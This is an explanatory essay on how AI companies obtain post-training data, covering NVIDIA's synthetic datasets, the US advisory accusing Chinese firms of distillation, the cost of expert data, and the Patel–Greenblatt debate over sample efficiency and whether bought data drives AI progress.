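In training examples for longer tasks, the steps matter as well as the final result. NVIDIA had MiniMax-M2.5 and a Qwen coding model fix real bugs from GitHub, and recorded every step. It discarded attempts that never ran the tests, kept repeating the same steps or left debugging commands in the finished code, since a model trained on them would learn the same habits.

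Copying a stronger model eventually stops helping. Ettinger and colleagues found that fine-tuning their model, Olmo, on additional reasoning traces from Qwen 3 32B made it worse. They instead paired Qwen 3 32B's answers with worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained Olmo to prefer the better answer in each pair, which raised its AIME 2025 score from 66.2 to 70.7. Reinforcement learning, in which Olmo learned from its own attempts, raised the score to 72.5, and a longer run raised it to 78.1.

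### Is a sampled dataset an independent source?

Some parts of these datasets are original. Many chat prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and running a program's tests adds information that wasn't in the model's answer. But the explanations, the reasoning and much of the knowledge come from the model that wrote the answers. That model's developer paid for its training, including any expert data used in it.

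The licences reflect this dependence. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), anyone who publishes a model trained on one of NVIDIA's synthetic instruction sets must meet conditions from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. The text also carries traces of the models that generated it, and the Olmo team had to remove answers that named other companies as the model's developer and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

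Like other forms of distillation, a dataset built from a stronger model's outputs mainly helps developers that are behind. Prompts with reliable graders depend less on the stronger model, because each new model writes its own attempts and can do better than the model that helped make the dataset.

NVIDIA used answers from models by DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and Moonshot AI, all of which publish open-weight models. The US government accuses all five companies of copying from closed American models. If it is right, some American open datasets are indirectly copied from closed American models.

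### The dispute over distillation

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names the five companies and a sixth, StepFun. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

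The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to unauthorised access and to what the companies took. They describe resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and premium subscriptions shared by whole teams. Such access breaks the American developers' terms of use. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) explains that distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models.

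China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, ahead of planned talks between the two governments (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026).

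American companies use distillation. NVIDIA's list of private data includes a search dataset made with Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. But NVIDIA may have had permission, so this doesn't show that it did what the agencies accuse the Chinese companies of doing.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese developers, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures distillation's overall role.

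The billions of tokens cited by the agencies could have a large effect on post-training. If Olmo's 2.25 million reasoning examples average 10,000 tokens each, they contain about 22 billion tokens, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could make up much of a fine-tuning set. But Chinese developers also reportedly spend about $500 million a year with American data suppliers, which suggests that copying doesn't give them everything they need.

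Part of the agencies' account cannot be right as written. They say DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. The error is a reason to want more evidence than the advisory provides, though it does not disprove the accusation.

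### Who will pay for original data?

Suppose a developer buys 20,000 expert tasks at $2,000 each, $40 million in total, and trains a model on them. A rival then buys 5 billion tokens of the model's answers for $75,000, at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4's output. The rival can train its own model to imitate the improved answers, though it doesn't get the tasks or their graders. An exclusive contract with the data supplier doesn't prevent this, because it covers the tasks but not the behaviour the model learned from them.

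Cheap copying therefore reduces the return on original data, especially for a developer that expects rivals to catch up quickly. But the first developer can still earn money from its lead while others copy. Olmo's results with Qwen's reasoning traces also suggest that a rival cannot keep improving through imitation alone. If every developer waited for someone else to buy the data, there would be no new abilities to copy.

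American developers can try to protect their investment. The agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts, sharing information about them, and subtly changing the answers those accounts receive, though changed answers could also harm honest customers whom a developer wrongly suspects. Developers can also hide their models' reasoning, which leaves less to imitate. Ettinger and colleagues found few models with visible reasoning when they looked for sources of preference data.

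### What open data still lacks

NVIDIA already had one of the largest open collections, so its purchases are a good guide to what open data lacks. For web research, its existing questions followed chains of four to eight facts in Wikidata, a public database. It worked with data vendors to get harder questions that take 50 to 100 searches. It also bought command-line tasks from Mercor and a mathematics set from Turing. For office work, it used tasks from AfterQuery in which the model reads a client's files and produces a finished spreadsheet or report.

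Realistic software is also hard to find in open collections. A builder that gives away a $300,000 clone of a program like Slack loses the chance to sell it. The best builders may be the software makers themselves, who know their products' unusual cases. Anthropic has partnered with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnered with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners often help create environments or tasks, which would give the AI companies access that volunteers lack.

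Open data also contains little specialist judgement. In Dolci's reinforcement-learning set, a Qwen model grades the open-ended chat answers. Only about 7 percent of the prompts come from a collection of college-level questions written by subject experts, and those questions have known answers. Expert rubrics, such as a lawyer's rubric for grading a difficult memo, would cover the many tasks that have no single correct answer.

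Synthetic data can fill part of this gap. NVIDIA released 4.3 billion tokens of legal data, some of it from regulations and much of it written by models. Adding it to a small model's training raised the average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, from 64.6 to 74.7. But much of the data is short exercises, such as identifying the type of a contract clause, and some of it closely resembles the test. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the model can give a client sound legal advice.

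## Whether bought data is what drives progress

AI companies buy what open datasets mostly lack, such as expert judgement and realistic practice tasks. In August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, debated how much this data drives progress in Patel's podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Patel, who compared old and new corpora with Jerry Han, believes that expert data underlies most of today's AI progress and that the need for so much of it exposes a weakness in how models learn. Greenblatt thinks progress would be at most a quarter slower if companies bought far less data.

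### Patel's argument

Patel set out his case in two essays, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and, in June 2026, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Together they make this argument:

1. Models need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing.
2. Models have improved recently mainly because developers widened and improved the training data, and much less because models learn more from each example.
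3. AI companies therefore have to pay experts to cover skills one at a time.
4. This spending shows that models still lack people's general ability to learn.

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given number of examples. Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, and that frontier models train on close to a million times as many. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 120,000 times as many as that person. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Almost anyone can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not yet taught models to do complex, open-ended work with the same robots.

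Patel sees reinforcement learning as another way to produce data, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so experts first have to supply worked examples. Patel points to job advertisements for people who turn old documents into polished Word files, and estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

Patel argues in the December essay that if models will soon learn on the job, training them in advance on web browsers and Excel is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. He describes a dinner where a biologist mentioned having to decide whether dots on a slide are macrophages, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. But a human assistant needs no special training run for this task, or for the next laboratory's slides, which look different.

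### Would larger models need less data?

Patel argues that the brain's size cannot explain why people need less data to learn than AI models do, even though larger models learn more from each token. The human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. The argument uses the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants.

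If a developer splits compute in the best way between parameters (N) and tokens (D), the penalty for too few parameters is β/α times the penalty for too few tokens:

A/N^α = (β/α) × B/D^β

An infinitely large model has no parameter penalty. It can therefore have a data penalty 1 + β/α times as large and still reach the same loss. Since the data penalty shrinks in proportion to D^β, the number of tokens can fall by a factor of

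(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the constants from the original Chinchilla paper (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), this factor is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Epoch AI's corrected constants give about 7. Dividing a gap of 120,000 by any of these figures would still leave more than 10,000.

The saving is larger for a model that starts with too few parameters for its data. Patel and Han write that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. At that ratio, the same formula gives a saving of a factor of about 160, which would cut the gap to roughly 700. Patel's factor of ten is therefore too low for the models he has in mind, but his conclusion still holds.

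The formula describes one training method, though, and holds the loss fixed. People are worse than language models at predicting the next token, so we can't place a human learner on the same curve. The calculation is good evidence that larger versions of today's models would still learn less efficiently than people, but it doesn't show how much data a different training method could save.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

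A June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety, disputed parts of it in the comments.

The essay's first objection is that people start with a lot of knowledge. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a key, finishing took more than 20 minutes. A new driver likewise already knows what roads and pedestrians are.

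Patel doubts that evolution could have given humans the equivalent of pretraining, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. His better reply is that prior knowledge cannot explain why a pretrained model still needs so many examples, when an educated person can learn a new programming language without being taught by a hundred professors.

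But pretrained models can also learn quickly from material they are given. The essay points out that a model can often use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once. Greenblatt told Patel that after an hour with a large program, a model can understand it as well as a person does after a few weeks, but not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. If that is right, models learn the basics of a new subject quickly but develop deep expertise slowly, and deep expertise is what companies pay experts for.

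Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. The essay estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by age 12, roughly 15 times the information in a text corpus of 40 trillion tokens. Patel's estimate for all the senses is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Both Patel and Byrnes reply that people born blind are just as intelligent, although Byrnes believes vision provides more than 99 percent of sensory data. This reply is strong because a source of data that people can do without is unlikely to explain why they learn so efficiently.

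Self-driving cars are also a poor example because the model that steers a Tesla has to run on a computer in the car with 16 gigabytes of memory. By the essay's estimate, that is room for about 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's entire training data is unfair, but nobody can take an existing algorithm, give it 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, add 30 hours of driving and get a competent driver. If someone could, he argues, Waymo and Tesla would have had a much easier time.

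In some narrow settings, machines already learn from as little experience as people. EfficientZero V2, a system that plans its moves using a learned model of each game, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. It did very badly on several games that require long exploration. It also reuses its experience many times and practises in games simulated by its learned model, and Byrnes thinks a comparison with people should count that simulated practice too.

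Developers had little reason to improve sample efficiency while new text was cheap. According to the essay, Yang and colleagues trained a text generator on a corpus, and the documents it produced provided up to 60 percent of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text. The ratio of 120,000 for Beam therefore exaggerates the difference between people and models. The difference remains despite the objections, but nobody has a reliable figure for a fair comparison.

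### Buying data and doing research on data

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "data". FineWeb is better than OpenWebText because researchers found better ways to extract and filter web pages, and nobody paid experts to write those pages. Greenblatt told Patel that he therefore counts this improvement as research, which takes chips and engineers. Patel and Han's comparison of corpora, which left out expert data, is evidence for the value of such research.

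Greenblatt similarly thinks that RL environments have become much better since 2024 mainly because companies have learned which ones to build and how, and because AI models do much of the building. Patel replied that it would have been very hard to make GPT-3.5 better at coding in 2022 without human experts. Greenblatt agrees that experts help but does not think a lack of them was the main limit.

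According to Epoch AI, open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, but this doesn't show that data matters most. Patel also uses this gap to argue that data drives progress, because rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers but cannot copy its training settings or design this way. However, a model's answers reflect everything it has learned, including what it learned from better algorithms or more compute. In his December essay, Patel suggested that poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering keep competitors close together, and all of these can also spread training methods.

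Other explanations for recent progress have some support. Kourabi and Dylan Patel (not Dwarkesh) attribute major gains to companies using more compute for RL. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year when data and model size stay the same. That would be a 17-fold gain over six years, well above the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han found for model recipes, although the two studies measure different things.

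The effects of data, compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) calls the success of RL partly a data breakthrough, because RL became practical only once models could already solve some tasks before RL training. If a company then spends ten times more compute on RL, the gain depends on the algorithm and the earlier data as well as the compute.

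### How much would less expert data slow progress?

After the debate, Greenblatt estimated that if each company fixed its spending on experts who write or label individual examples at about $100 million a year, progress would be less than 25 percent slower. Three years of progress would then take at most four.

His main reason is that researchers and the compute for experiments cost much more. At the rate EconoTimes reported for the first half of 2026, $100 million is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's yearly bill for compute and infrastructure. In the debate, Greenblatt guessed that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. He also said that cutting expert data to a quarter, which would undo its last two doublings, would not make a huge difference.

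Patel cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which sells coding environments, as evidence that expert data is valuable. Greenblatt answered that if spending measures importance, compute is far more important. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5 percent of the economy, but the economy would stop without it.

The oil example is a fair warning against judging an input by its cost. What matters is whether a company can make up for missing expert data with more of something else. In the simplest model where it can,

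progress = C^(1 − s) × D^s

where C is spending on compute, D is spending on expert data and s is the share of the budget that goes to expert data. The opposite extreme is that a company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels. The table shows what would happen in each case if a company cut its expert data from $1 billion to $100 million a year:

| Can compute replace expert data? | Compute spending for each dollar of data | Slowdown |
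|---|---|---|
| Yes | $20 | 10 percent |
| Yes | $10 | 19 percent |
| No | any amount | 90 percent |

Greenblatt's estimate fits the first two rows, and Patel's oil example fits the last. How much bought data drives progress probably varies by subject. Companies can already replace some expert work on coding with generated tasks, but much less of the work on legal memos. Patel also argues that companies spend more on compute than on data partly because compute is easier to scale up. If they want more good expert data than suppliers can make, their spending understates the data's value.

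Greenblatt's estimate also assumes a smaller cut than the oil example, in which a country has no oil at all. At $2,000 each, $100 million still buys 50,000 tasks, about twice the number of GitHub coding tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2. The first 50,000 tasks could be essential even if the next half a million help only a little.

Greenblatt has two further reasons for thinking the loss would be small. He believes most human labelling needs decent general judgement more than expertise that the models lack. He also says Anthropic does not seem to hire large numbers of mathematicians or cybersecurity experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields. The second reason is weak evidence, because companies reveal little about what they buy. Software can also check many answers in both fields, so progress there is weaker evidence about law or medicine.

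### Does the need for special data show weak generalization?

A company could have good commercial reasons to buy training data even if its models learned as quickly as people. Suppose $1 million of expert tasks teaches a model to use a tax program, and a million customers need that skill. The data costs $1 per customer. If every customer instead spent an hour teaching the model, at $50 an hour, it would cost $50 per customer.

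The existence of this market is therefore weak evidence of how well models generalize. The amount of data per skill is better evidence for Patel's view, because a model that learned like a person would need one good course instead of hundreds of experts. Patel accepted that it is cheaper to teach a skill once when it involves common tools such as browsers, but argued that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company, which developers cannot supply in advance.

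Pretraining offers some hope that models could pick up such knowledge themselves. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict ordinary text, but the model could also perform many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Greenblatt expects something similar from RL on a very wide range of environments, if they require the model to work out unfamiliar situations and learn from feedback with limited resources. With enough of this practice, a model might learn on the job to be an engineer at the chip maker TSMC, without having trained on TSMC's work.

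Patel is sceptical because even very clever people do badly in fields they don't know. He says a bright graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran would have no idea what to do. Greenblatt answers that a talented generalist with time to study, practise and talk to people would do fairly well, because most fields are shallower than they look.

The experiments so far support Patel more than Greenblatt. Models improved far more in the environment they practised in than in others, though most of the models tested were small. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, also calls generalization from RL fairly limited so far. Greenblatt points to large improvements since GPT-4 in essay writing and other work that is hard to score automatically. But companies also bought many rubrics for such work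 in those years, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice on other tasks.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Patel's view assumes a model learns to do something only from examples of it. Nobody had examples of an AI with today's abilities to train on, so models must have built those abilities from simpler ones. The assumption is more convincing for broadly described skills than for narrow ones. Models can fix bugs in programs they have never seen, so they don't need examples of every bug, but it is much harder to find a model that programs well without having trained on any code.

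Even if today's models generalize poorly, future training methods might do better. Forethought distinguishes between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can train a network to master either game. AI companies could therefore search for a more efficient learning algorithm using models that learn inefficiently. In December 2025 Patel found it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could find one. After the debate in August 2026, he wrote that Greenblatt had made a "pretty good case" that automated research could greatly speed up progress.

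### Better environments and models that build their own

Greenblatt did not expect better RL environments to cause a sudden jump in AI abilities, as some people predicted in 2025. Those people argued that companies had been using poor environments and would soon get good ones. Greenblatt replied that companies had already been improving their environments during late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend included those gains. He argued that a steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which looks dramatic to the people working on it, and that progress would slow without new ones.

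This is a good argument against expecting a jump, but it also partly supports Patel. If better environments are part of the trend, the trend depends on companies continuing to get them. The dispute is then about whether human experts have to make those environments.

At the time, Greenblatt thought that models would struggle to build good environments mostly by themselves. He guessed that an engineer needs a few days to build a new class of environment, so a model might need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80 percent of the time to do the same work. He expected models to reach that level in about three years. He saw no reason to expect a sudden threshold, since models would help people build environments long before they could do it alone.

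By August 2026 he was telling Patel that companies used "huge amounts of AI labor" for this work. StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, a summary of the episode, reports that Cursor, which trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceX, discussed using earlier versions of a model to build practice environments for the next one. Cursor sponsored the episode, and the summary gives no figures. Published research, such as DeepSeek's gains from automatically generated tool-use tasks, is firmer evidence that the method works. But no company has disclosed what share of its environments models build, or how much human correction those environments need.

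Greenblatt thinks AI research offers many tasks with clear scores, such as finding a subtle bug planted in a model's training code or training a small model to a given loss in half the time.

Forethought argues that developers have so far improved data quality mostly by drawing on what people already know or have built. If models surpass the best human experts, they would have to create better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by practising on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it. In any field where models surpass the experts, paying experts to write example answers would help less and less.

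### What would settle the question

Greenblatt proposed a test to Patel in which the model Claude Mythos 5 would build two post-training pipelines, both with access to internet data. One would use the best current methods and very little expert data, and the other would use 2024 methods and a lot of expert data. Greenblatt expects the pipeline with current methods to do quite well.

This test would change the methods and the data at the same time. Four pipelines would separate their effects:

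| | Little expert data | A lot of expert data |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 methods | Starting point | Shows the gain from data alone |
| Current methods | Shows the gain from methods alone | Shows whether the two gains add up |

Using Mythos to write the tasks is also a problem, because it has probably been trained on expert data already and could pass that knowledge on through the tasks. A cleaner experiment would use a model that had never been trained on commissioned data, though such a model might be too weak to write good tasks.

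A company could also test this directly by training one model with all its purchased expert tasks, another with a quarter of them and a third with none, using the savings to buy more compute for the second and third. If Greenblatt is right, the model trained with a quarter of the tasks would do almost as well as the one trained with all of them, whereas Patel's view implies a large drop.

To test generalization, the company could remove only the accounting tasks, then measure how well the model does accounting and how well it learns an unfamiliar office job from a few examples. If its accounting hardly got worse, practice in other fields must have made up for the missing tasks. If it got much worse, that would support the claim that companies have to buy data for each skill separately.

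Outsiders can't run these experiments at the scale of a frontier model. Patel and Han list the value of more high-quality data, in both pretraining and post-training, among the questions they would like others to study. Purchase records could also help, because if models are becoming better general learners, each generation should need fewer expert tasks to reach a given standard in a new field. AI companies and their suppliers could check this, but they don't publish the records.
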